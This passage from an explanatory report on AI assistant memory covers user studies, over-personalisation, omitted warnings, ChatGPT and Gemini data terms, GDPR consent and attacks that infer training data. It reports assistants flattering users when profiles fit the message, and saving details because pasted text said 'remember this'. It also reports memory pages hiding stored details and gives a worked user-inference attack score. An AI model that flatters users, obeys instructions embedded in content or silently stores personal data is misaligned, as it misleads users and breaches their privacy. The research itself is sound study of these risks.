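| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Only the aggressive instructions produced a clear difference between the two answers. The gaps under cautious and ordinary instructions were smaller than five or six points, which is how much chance alone would typically shift them even if each set of instructions had received a third of the judgements.

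The choice of model mattered more. People preferred Gemini's answers without memory to those with it by almost two to one, but leaned towards the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude. The exact figures are uncertain, because no weighting of the three models' results gives the overall result for ordinary instructions, so at least one row must contain an error or leave out some judgements.

People can prefer an answer without memory to one that uses a relevant memory. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory scheduled the main session for noon because, according to a stored note, the participant was most productive then. The participant rated the other answer much better, though it was vaguer about the hour. It also included an evening rehearsal and a final check the next morning. The participant gave no reason for the rating,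 so the fuller plan may have mattered more than the memory.

Ten participants repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Many of the slight preferences may therefore have been close to arbitrary.

The percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose pairs with large differences. They also tried to exclude questions that depended on an earlier conversation, which are probably the ones where a history helps most. The memories were short summaries, not full behavioural records. If Ines had taken part, the models might have received the summary "prefers brief emails", but they would not have received the emails themselves.

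### Automatic judges liked memory more than users did

Many of the tests in earlier sections used a language model to score answers. The researchers checked such judges against the 291 comparisons in which a participant had called one answer much better. Participants chose the answer with memory in 45% of these comparisons. GPT-5.2, with the memories in its context, chose it in 67%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, chose it in 81%.

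The judges were also poor at predicting individual choices. GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time and Skywork 52.9%, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it chose the answer with memory only 20% of the time. Its choices depended heavily on whether it could see the personal information that the answer used.

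Some tests are designed to reward the use of memory. The judge in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) passes an answer if it seems to take the user's preference into account in a way that an answer without memory does not, even if the answer is no better. This is a reasonable test of whether a model acts on what it knows, but a developer who optimised an assistant for such a score could end up with behaviour like that produced by the aggressive instructions. The same caution applies to the LUNAR test, whose judge scored answers for how fully and deeply they drew on a user's app logs.

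### Learning when people want memory used

The researchers next trained a reward model on participants' choices. They showed a language model ten comparisons at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and asked it to propose criteria that would explain the choices. Merging duplicates typically left 12 criteria. The researchers then scored every pair of answers on each criterion and fitted a logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each criterion when predicting a person's choice. The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in the training data.

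The two largest weights were for headings and length, which are unrelated to memory. People tended to prefer answers that were longer and had more headings. The next three weights were for memory criteria: whether the memories were relevant to the question, whether they justified what the answer assumed about the person, and whether the answer assumed more than the question implied. The criteria unrelated to memory alone gave 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the memory criteria alone.

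The 55.0% baseline makes the reward model look better than it is, because it ignores which language model wrote the answers. A rule that always picked the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the answer without memory for Gemini, would have been right on 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%. Most of the reward model's advantage over that rule came from GPT-5.2's answers, where the reward model scored 66% and the rule scored 52%.

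*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes 72.8% as close to 73.9%, the rate at which participants repeated their strong preferences when retested. But by the same reasoning as for Ines's mail sorting, a perfect predictor could match about 85% of their answers. The retest covered only 46 strong preferences, so the 85% is a rough estimate.

The model applies the same weights to everybody, so it has learned what people in general want from memory, not what a particular user wants. The researchers have not yet used it to train an assistant.

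### When personalisation was more welcome

Other studies suggest that people like some kinds of personalisation more than others. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred the personalised answer in 62% of comparisons. Those answers differed mainly in when the assistant offered help, how much it did without asking, and how it communicated. Participants also favoured answers that asked before acting. For Ines, personalised timing might mean waiting until after a client meeting to raise a late delivery, which doesn't require mentioning anything about her.

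How the system personalises may matter too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models fine-tuned on users' preferences both to unpersonalised models and to models given the same kind of information in a prompt. The 87-person study, by contrast, tested only memories placed in the context, so its results may not apply to an assistant trained on a person's choices.

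Akbulut and colleagues' own experiment shows why such studies need a comparison group. They asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. The assistant remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a survey-based profile for another, and had no personal information for a third. How competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with personalisation. A researcher who followed only users of a personalised assistant could easily have attributed these changes to the personalisation.

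People may also want an assistant to remember some parts of their lives and not others. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) asked 20 people about ChatGPT's memory in software development. Those with saved memories generally found them accurate, though some memories were outdated or came from one-off conversations. Overall, participants preferred memory limited to a project over memory of personal details, and one said the assistant should feel like a machine.

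### Personal details where they don't belong

Over-personalisation often starts with a preference that is true but irrelevant to the request. Someone who likes music with a strong rhythm may ask for something to fall asleep to, and an assistant that applies the stored preference will suggest lively tracks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, 2026) tested whether models can avoid this mistake. In the simplest version of the test, they gave people and models a request and one preference, and asked whether to ignore the preference, let it contribute to the answer, or let it determine the answer. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly.

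| | Should ignore it | Should let it contribute | Should let it determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models did badly even though they had been instructed to check whether the preference applied. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them 75% of the time, while the best model did so 12% of the time.

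Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model in their table did worst. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better. The participants judged invented preferences rather than their own, so their 86% shows that they could recognise a sensible use of someone's preference, but not that they would want their own preferences used in the same way.

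The researchers' remedy is to work backwards from the wording of the request:

P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

Suppose a user's history makes it 60% likely that they want lively music and 40% likely that they want calm music. People who want lively music might ask for something to fall asleep to 1% of the time, and people who want calm music 20% of the time. If this user makes that request, the chance that they want lively music falls to about 7%, which is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 divided by the sum of 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. An assistant that combined history with the current request in this way corrected nearly 80% of a set of known mistakes from a commercial product.

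*OP-Bench* examines how irrelevant memories get into answers. Its 1,700 questions include one about the difference between two web protocols, from a user who mostly talks about cooking. The memory systems tested returned memories even for questions like this, apparently because they were designed to miss as little as possible. The language models then gave these memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how strongly a model weighs each piece of text internally, but a high value does not prove that the text changed the answer.

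Discarding notes unlike the question would help with the web protocols, but some irrelevant notes closely resemble the question. If Ines asks how restaurants price their menus, her notes about pricing design work will look relevant even if she is only curious. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop was inevitable, since a model with no memories cannot bring up a user's life at the wrong moment. Filtering or condensing the notes before giving them to the model recovered some of the loss, but the filters that helped most also made the models worse at answering questions that required memory.

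Personal information can also narrow an answer without appearing in it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice and counted how many of the options useful to a particular user each model mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without personal data, 66% with retrieved conversations, and 34% with a short profile of the user.

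Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information greatly reduced irrelevant references but restored few of the missing options. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such references rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, while the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31% to 39%. Wang and colleagues found that annotators' usefulness ratings did not change in proportion to these shifts. Some people may prefer a shorter list, but it is also hard for readers to notice that an option has been left out if they have never seen it.

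### A preference for short answers can remove a warning

Participants in the 87-person study saw both answers and could notice what one of them lacked, but a real user sees only one. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what an assistant leaves out when it has stored the note "Prefers short, simple answers". In one of the 100 everyday decisions tested, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to mention carbon monoxide.

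The note made all five models more likely to omit at least one critical item. The share of answers with an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these answers gave no indication that anything was missing. Brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions, since one of Gemini's answers to the generator question kept the warning about distance in only 23 words.

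The note also led some models to make choices for the user. When a user asks whether to buy term or whole life insurance, for instance, an assistant should explain the trade-off, because the answer depends on what the user values. With the note, Gemini and DeepSeek picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% and 33% of such cases. Without the note, no model did so in more than 3% of them.

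Inferred preferences had a smaller and less certain effect. In an unrelated chat, a user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers. The models usually saved this as a lasting trait, and four of the five then left out critical items more often. But some of that increase also appeared after the same chat without the remark. After subtracting that part, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase.

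Cahyono tried two remedies on users whose notes described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who had also asked the assistant to keep things simple. One was an instruction never to omit critical information and to admit when details were missing. It reduced unacknowledged gaps to 2–8% of answers, but much of the critical information was still missing. Gemini omitted a critical item 58% of the time, down from 68%.

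In the other remedy, the model first used the question and the facts of the situation to list the points the user must know, without seeing the profile, and then adapted the answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models.

### Whether a history makes an assistant flatter its user

An assistant can learn from a profile what the user would like to hear. Researchers disagree about how much models use this, partly because they have run quite different tests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues found that a user's profile made models agree more often with claims they should have challenged (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in agreement with wrong answers to factual questions (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, 2026).

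| | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Kelley and Riedl (factual test) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | An invented person for whom the researchers had written the message | A randomly chosen invented person |
| Message | An open-ended message designed to invite agreement | A multiple-choice question in law or philosophy, with the user insisting on a wrong answer |
| What counted as flattery | Failing to challenge a claim that needed it, as judged by a language model | Choosing the user's wrong answer |
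| Models | 14 | 9 |
| Effect of the profile | Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points | No systematic change |

The most important difference is probably whether the profile fitted the message. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a different person's profile, inappropriate agreement barely changed. Kelley and Riedl assigned all their profiles at random, so their result is close to what one would expect from that control. The type of question may also matter, because a law question has one correct answer, while a claim about the user's own talent leaves more room for agreement. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by about 15 points, with or without a profile.

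The matched profiles are the better guide to a personal assistant, because a real user's history always belongs to the person asking. But the seven points come from messages written to provoke flattery, so they don't measure how often flattery happens in ordinary use. The effect also ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, and it was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

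Kelley and Riedl found clearer effects on open-ended questions. When models gave personal advice, a user profile made their answers more emotionally supportive in 66% of comparisons, but also made the models more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, a profile made models more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. Over ten rounds of argument, having the profile did not significantly increase how often models reversed their position, but arguments based on the user's personal experiences did.

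Both studies used invented people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, although results varied with the model and the kind of context. Models also reflected users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. This is consistent with the explanation that a profile affects answers only when it matches the message.

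Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether raters in general prefer agreement. If they do, training on their pooled choices would reward flattery. In three large collections of human choices between answers, raters chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5, 8.6 and 10.6 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The collections combine many people's choices, so they can't show how much flattery a model would learn from one person's clicks.

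## What ChatGPT and Gemini collect, and what their users agreed to

The 87 people who compared answers with and without memory could edit their memories before a model used them. In ordinary use, ChatGPT writes most of its memories by itself, and users may not know what those memories contain.

### Memories that nobody asked for

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in the United States and Europe. The users had obtained copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, and donated them for research. The histories of 65 users contained memories, 2,050 in all.

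ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without a request that the researchers could detect. They searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found one in 84 cases. This method would miss requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Bea". The search terms they list are also in English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

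A larger study with a broader search found nearly the same result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and classified 95.4% of the updates as automatic. Both figures are based on whether users asked ChatGPT to save something, and some who didn't ask may still have been happy for it to decide what to save.

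Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the memories. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Health was the most common sensitive kind, and 35% of participants had a health detail in memory. These labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time. The 28% also understates how many memories are legally personal data. The GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person, so almost any memory about an account's owner would qualify.

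Of the memories, 52% described someone's mental state. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. But nearly three quarters of this group recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary goals and preferences, so a note that Ines prefers short emails would count.

GPT-4o judged 77% of the memories to be direct statements or paraphrases of what people had written, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to have weak or no support. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana," though someone could ask the same question while choosing a present for a nephew.

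Zaman and Hoque focused on health, and report that 41% of the memories contained health disclosures. That figure is probably too high, because most of these "disclosures" were ages, genders or occupations. The same classifier also gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which was meant for text without personal health data, so it must have given that score to at least 1,600 of the memories it had labelled as health disclosures. By the risk scores, 18% of memories carried some risk to health privacy, and 3.6% carried a high risk, for example because they named the user's clinic or a stigmatised condition.

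They also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded a persistent dry cough and an evening fever, a note that could remain long after the user had recovered. However, there is no sign in their totals that ChatGPT favoured the most sensitive details. High-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memories, while symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memory.

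### OpenAI's account of user control

OpenAI's help pages differ on who decides what ChatGPT saves. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT itself saves as useful context. The second description fits the evidence, but a user who read only the first would expect far fewer memories.

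According to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. This training evidently doesn't always work. If 7% of the 2,050 donated memories contained special-category data, that is about 140 memories, but the researchers found only 84 requests to save anything. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory, but Zaman and Hoque did not always see a notification when they tested this.

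Both studies describe a system that OpenAI has since replaced as the default. OpenAI announced the new system in *Dreaming* in June 2026. A background process now draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting a summary of the user, so often no single message triggers a memory. Users can still switch back to the old list. Zaman and Hoque report that the data users can export no longer seems to include memory entries, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat either study. A user in the EU could still formally request all the personal data OpenAI holds about them, since that right doesn't depend on what the export tool provides.

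### What users can see and delete

People can only control memories that they know about. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much of an assistant's memory its user can see. In June and July 2026, they invented two people with about 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in conversations with five assistants, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They deleted the conversations but kept the saved memory, then compared the details shown on each assistant's memory page with those the assistant revealed when asked about each one. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

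| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details revealed by specific questions | Answers revealing a detail, before deleting the memory | Answers revealing a detail, after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 35% | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | about 26% | 13% |

ChatGPT's memory page left out nearly half of the details that ChatGPT could repeat when asked specific questions. Asking it the general question "What do you remember about me?" revealed fewer details than the page did, at 31%. OpenAI acknowledges that the newer memory summary can omit details. Only Claude's page showed as many details as the specific questions revealed.

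The results on deletion are harder to interpret. After the researchers had deleted everything, Copilot still revealed details in 24% of its answers, and the details were unusual enough that it was unlikely to have guessed them. But in a second experiment, which differed only in how the researchers had first presented the details, the figure was 2%. Something other than Copilot's normal handling of deletion, perhaps timing, may have affected one of the results. OpenAI also allows up to 30 days for deleting what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats after a user turns that feature off. A 48-hour test can therefore show that users can't count on the information disappearing within two days, but not that a company keeps it permanently. The study used free accounts and a small sample of two invented people.

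In the second experiment, the researchers pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this", as a user might when asking for help with an email. The share of details stored rose by 25 percentage points for Copilot, 16 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. The assistants had apparently treated words in the pasted text as instructions from the user. All the details were about the account's owner, but the same could happen with details about other people. If a supplier's email asks Ines to remember that he is in hospital until the 12th, and she pastes it in to get help with a reply, the assistant might save his hospital stay to her account's memory.

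### What Google does with connected email

An inbox holds much more than most people would type into a chatbot. Google's terms for using AI with Gmail depend on the product. Gemini inside Gmail can summarise a thread or draft a reply, and Google says it processes only the request and doesn't keep the data afterwards (eWeek, *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*). Google also says it doesn't train its foundational models on personal emails (Thurrott, *Google Reiterates That It Will Not Train AI With Your Gmail Data*).

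Users can also connect Gmail to the separate Gemini app or to Google Search, where a chatbot called AI Mode can use it. Google calls the personalised version of these connections Personal Intelligence. The table summarises the terms for personal accounts. Its sources are Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the accompanying answers, last updated in August, and an older help page on connecting Gmail to Search. The entry on advertising in Search reflects a change in October.

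| | Gemini app | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving emails to answer requests | Yes, if the user connects Gmail | Yes, if the user connects Gmail |
| Training models | On saved chats, but not directly on the inbox | On summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails, but not directly on the inbox |
| Human review | A sample of chats, which can include email content | A sample of interactions, including email excerpts |
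| Personalised advertising | Not from chats, as of August 2026 | Permitted since 16 October 2026 if the user has connected Gmail |

Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini doesn't train directly on the Gmail inbox, but on limited information such as prompts. The word "directly" matters because text from emails may still be used for training. On the Search help page, Google explains that it trains models on the summaries and excerpts it produces while answering, and that when an email is short or especially relevant, the "summary" may be the email itself. If Ines asks when her paper will arrive, and the answer is in a two-line message from the supplier, those two lines could become training data, although Google says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in them.

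When the Gemini app's Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and may train models on them. Turning it off stops training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, but also disconnects Gmail. Google doesn't train on temporary chats, but under its terms, users can't refuse training on ordinary chats and keep Gmail connected.

Human reviewers check a sample of chats for quality and safety. Google removes the link to the user's account before sending chats to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. For Search, what reviewers see can again include an entire short email.

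The most recent change concerns advertising. Google's privacy policy used to rule out personalised ads based on the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos. A new version, which took effect on 16 October 2026, added an exception, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). It covers users who choose to make this content available to other Google services that support personalised ads, for example through Personal Intelligence. Sood (2026) notes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google still doesn't use the content for targeted ads by default. The new wording permits such ads, but it isn't evidence of how many Google has shown.

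Business accounts have different terms. The Search connection requires a personal account, and Google directs people with work or school accounts to separate terms for the Gemini app. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal accounts if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, but by default it doesn't train on content from business accounts. The protection of the emails in Ines's inbox therefore depends partly on her subscription, which the people who write to her can't see.

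### Whether connecting an inbox amounts to consent

The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on six legal grounds, one of which is consent. For users in the EU and the United Kingdom, Google relies on its contract with the user when it retrieves an email to answer a request. To develop and train models, it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground that applies only if the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's. It asks for consent to use certain features, including Gemini's Memory. So when Ines connects her inbox, Google doesn't treat her click as consent to training. She can object to the training, but Google doesn't have to ask her first.

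The GDPR's standard for consent is a useful test of what a user has really agreed to. Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and the user must be able to withdraw it.

To be informed, Ines would have to know what Google does with her emails and roughly what it could infer from them. The terms for the Gemini app and for Search differ, so she would need to read both, plus the general privacy policy. If she read only that Google doesn't train directly on her inbox, she wouldn't learn that a short email could end up in the training data. On the Search help page, Google advises people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information they wouldn't want used for training. Few people could follow that advice, because almost every inbox contains such information.

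Specific consent means agreeing to each purpose separately. A user who connects Gmail to Search gives all of Google's Search services access to it, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and Translate, and permits training as well as answers. Someone who connected Gmail in September did so when the policy ruled out ads based on its content. Since the October change, the same connection appears to permit them. If Google didn't ask that person again, the September choice can't count as agreement to those ads.

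Google does better at making the choice free. The connections are off by default, and AI Mode and the Gemini app both work without them. But Ines can't let the Gemini app search her mail without also allowing training on her ordinary chats, even though finding an email doesn't depend on training future models. Where a company relies on consent, the GDPR treats this kind of bundling as a reason to doubt that the consent is free, but Google doesn't rely on consent for this training. An employee whose employer has connected the company's mail may have no choice.

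Ines can disconnect Gmail at any time to prevent further retrieval. Disconnecting it from Search doesn't delete what Google has already saved in her Search history, which it can keep training on until she deletes it separately. If she deletes an email from Gmail, the Gemini app may keep using it for several days. ChatGPT has a button labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes it bring up a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. None of these controls removes what a model has already learned from training. The GDPR partly allows this, since withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

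### Correspondents, who agreed to nothing

Suppose Tomas, one of Ines's suppliers, writes that a delivery will be late because his daughter is in hospital. Ines then connects her inbox to Gemini. Tomas may use another email provider and never have seen Google's terms, but Google can now process what he wrote about his daughter. In Europe, Google again relies on legitimate interests, and cites the example of summarising an email from a named contact.

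The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article, helps to explain what might be wrong with this. In her view, privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not to stay secret. Whether it does so depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Zaman and Hoque apply the theory to ChatGPT's memory, where a symptom that someone mentions to get advice in one conversation can become part of a lasting profile.

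Tomas told Ines about his daughter so that she would understand the delay. The information still serves that purpose if Ines tells her business partner, or if an assistant includes it in a private summary for her. If a reviewer reads it to judge the quality of an answer, or Google uses it to train a model or choose an ad, the recipient and the purpose have both changed. Tomas might reasonably object to these uses while accepting the summary.

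Changing norms are a difficulty for the theory. People now expect software to scan their email for spam, and they may come to expect assistants to read it too. Nissenbaum allows for this by accepting a new flow of information if it serves the aims and values of the setting better than the old one. Spam filtering plausibly passes this test because it helps people reach one another. Training is harder to defend. It may improve everyone's assistant, but it does little to help Tomas and Ines deal with each other, and Tomas might write less frankly if he knew about it.

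Under a related GDPR rule called purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. Google can reply that it names training as a purpose in its terms and takes steps to reduce personal information before training. But Google gave those terms to Ines, and Tomas wrote only to explain a delay.

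His email also contains health data, which a company can't process on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It needs a further justification, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, and Ines can't consent for Tomas's daughter. It is hard to say how strictly this rule should apply to a health detail that turns up by chance in somebody's inbox, but such details are common enough that a provider can expect to receive them.

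Ines's own use may be exempt from the GDPR, which doesn't apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives private correspondence as an example. This household exemption probably covers Ines when she asks an assistant to find her sister's messages about a holiday. It doesn't cover her dealings with Tomas, because running a design firm is a professional activity, so she needs her own legal ground for putting her clients' and suppliers' messages through an assistant.

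The exemption depends on who is processing the data and why, so it can cover a person's use of an email but not a company's use of the same email. The preamble adds that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for people's private activities. Google is at least serving Ines's private purpose when it finds the sister's message for her, but when it trains a model for millions of customers, it is pursuing a purpose of its own, which is neither personal nor domestic. The exemption therefore does not cover a provider's training, even when every email in the inbox is private.

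Correspondents have rights against the provider, including the right to object, but they would first have to find out that the provider holds their data. Some laws elsewhere protect them less. California's consumer privacy law, for example, lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, which may not cover what Google obtained about Tomas from Ines's inbox.

### The providers' case

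Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* defends the feature largely by stressing that users decide whether to connect any apps and which ones, and by showing how useful the connection can be. Its author describes needing the family van's licence plate number at a shop counter and getting it from Gemini, which had found it in a photo. Gemini also tries to show where an answer came from, and users can correct it or ask for an answer without personalisation. OpenAI's main argument for memory is that people don't have to explain their circumstances again in every conversation.

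These benefits are plausible, even though the 87-person study found no general preference for answers that used memory. Ines could save a lot of time if an assistant found the delivery terms she agreed with Tomas two years ago. But that benefit comes from retrieval, the use her correspondents have least reason to object to. The case for training rests instead on better products for everybody. OpenAI's help page describes the training setting as independent of memory, which suggests that a company can separate training from retrieval.

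All of these controls belong to the account's owner, so they protect Tomas only if Ines thinks of him. Software could help her protect him. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a request to remove its connection to the user before it reaches the assistant. For instance, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 requests, the researchers judged that roughly nine in ten rewritten versions still got a useful answer. A similar filter might replace Tomas's explanation with "a supplier's delivery will be late", but the researchers did not test the tool on other people's details.

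## How a model of one person can leak or be misused

A company's terms describe how it intends to use a person's history. But a model trained on that history can reveal parts of it to outsiders, and anyone who obtains the model can use it to imitate or influence the person.

### Detecting whose texts trained a model

Training a language model on someone's emails also raises the probability it assigns to that person's other emails. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues used this in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) to work out whether a person's writing was in a model's training data. The attacker needs a few texts by the person and the probability the model assigns to each. These texts don't have to be ones the model was trained on.

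A high probability alone proves little, because any model finds "Thanks, see you Thursday" easy to predict. The attacker therefore compares the fine-tuned model, p, with a reference model, r, that never saw the person's data. The original model from before fine-tuning will do. For m texts x₁ to xₘ, the score is the average log-likelihood ratio:

T = (1/m) Σ ln( p(xᵢ) / r(xᵢ) )

Suppose an attacker has three of Ines's emails:

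| Email | ln r(x) | ln p(x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, see you Thursday" | −20 | −19 | 1 |
| A refusal of a rush job | −240 | −231 | 9 |
| A note about deposits | −180 | −175 | 5 |

The average difference is 5, so the fine-tuned model typically assigns Ines's emails about 150 times the probability that the reference model does (e⁵ ≈ 148). If people outside the training data usually score about 1, the attacker can conclude that her emails were probably in it. The thank-you note has the highest probability of the three emails but contributes the least evidence.

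Kandpal and colleagues tested the score on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights. They reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen person outside it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Fine-tuning data | What counted as a user | Users | Median texts per user | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | A sender's address | 136 | 279 | 88% |
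| News articles | A website | 2,839 | 87 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | A username | 5,194 | 144 | 56% |

People are most exposed when they supply a large share of the training data or write unlike everyone else. Both factors help explain the Enron result, since there were few senders and emails contain names, addresses and signatures. In the news data, adding the same five tokens to all of a user's texts raised the AUROC from 63% to 69%, so Ines's standard sign-off could make her easier to detect. On the Enron data, a single email was enough for an AUROC of 73%.

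An AUROC of 88% is not enough to say confidently that a particular person's mail was in the training data. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the training data, the attack found 4.4% of the Enron senders whose mail the model had trained on. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 28%.

### What a personal adapter can hold

The 2023 attack reveals only that someone's data helped train a shared model, which matters most when belonging to the group is sensitive, as it is for patients with a rare disease. If an adapter is trained on Ines's data alone and the file carries her name, its source is obvious. If the file is unnamed, someone could still identify her by comparing how well the adapter predicts different people's texts, much as personal chess models have been used to identify anonymous players. The greater risk is that the adapter reveals what her records contained.

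One way to test this is membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) applied fifteen membership inference attacks to three language models fine-tuned with LoRA. Some of the attacks compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which is easy to obtain when its weights are public. The attacks reached an AUROC of 0.775 even with cautious training settings. The training data came from standard language tasks, so this result may not hold for a model trained on one person's mailbox.

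Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the most an adapter can store. They trained adapters on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so the adapters could predict them only by memorizing them. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number. At 2 bits each, the 4.19 million numbers in a typical personal adapter could hold about a megabyte, or more than a thousand short emails word for word. That is a rough ceiling, because ordinary training isn't designed to fill an adapter with exact text. On one pretrained model, though, adapters on the attention layers, where personal adapters often go, stored less than a quarter as much as adapters of similar size elsewhere.

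The training method made a larger difference. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training examples for a simple task. Ordinary fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that LongNAP uses to predict phone actions, stored none. GRPO rewards only what the model itself produces, and a model almost never guesses a secret by chance. So if Ines once emailed a door code, an adapter trained to reproduce her emails might retain it, while one trained on rewards for predicting her actions probably would not. But LongNAP also keeps written notes about its user, which could contain the code. Tan and colleagues' experiments used small models and artificial tasks.

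Storing fewer numbers per person limits what can leak. Sui and colleagues keep eight trained numbers for each user, which hold 128 bits at 16 bits each, the equivalent of 16 characters of text. But their system also needs the user's history, which someone still has to protect.

A personal adapter is convenient to steal because it is small and contains little except personal information. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that a thief can reconstruct training text from an adapter far more easily than from a large fine-tuned model. *Separable Expert Architecture* adds that if the shared model is public, a thief could load the stolen files onto a private copy. The thief could then query it without limits or monitoring.

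### What an agent's choices reveal

When an assistant deals with other people on its user's behalf, its choices can reveal information about the user, even to someone without access to the adapter or the records. If Ines's assistant turns down every Friday appointment that Tomas proposes, he can infer that she keeps Fridays free without being told.

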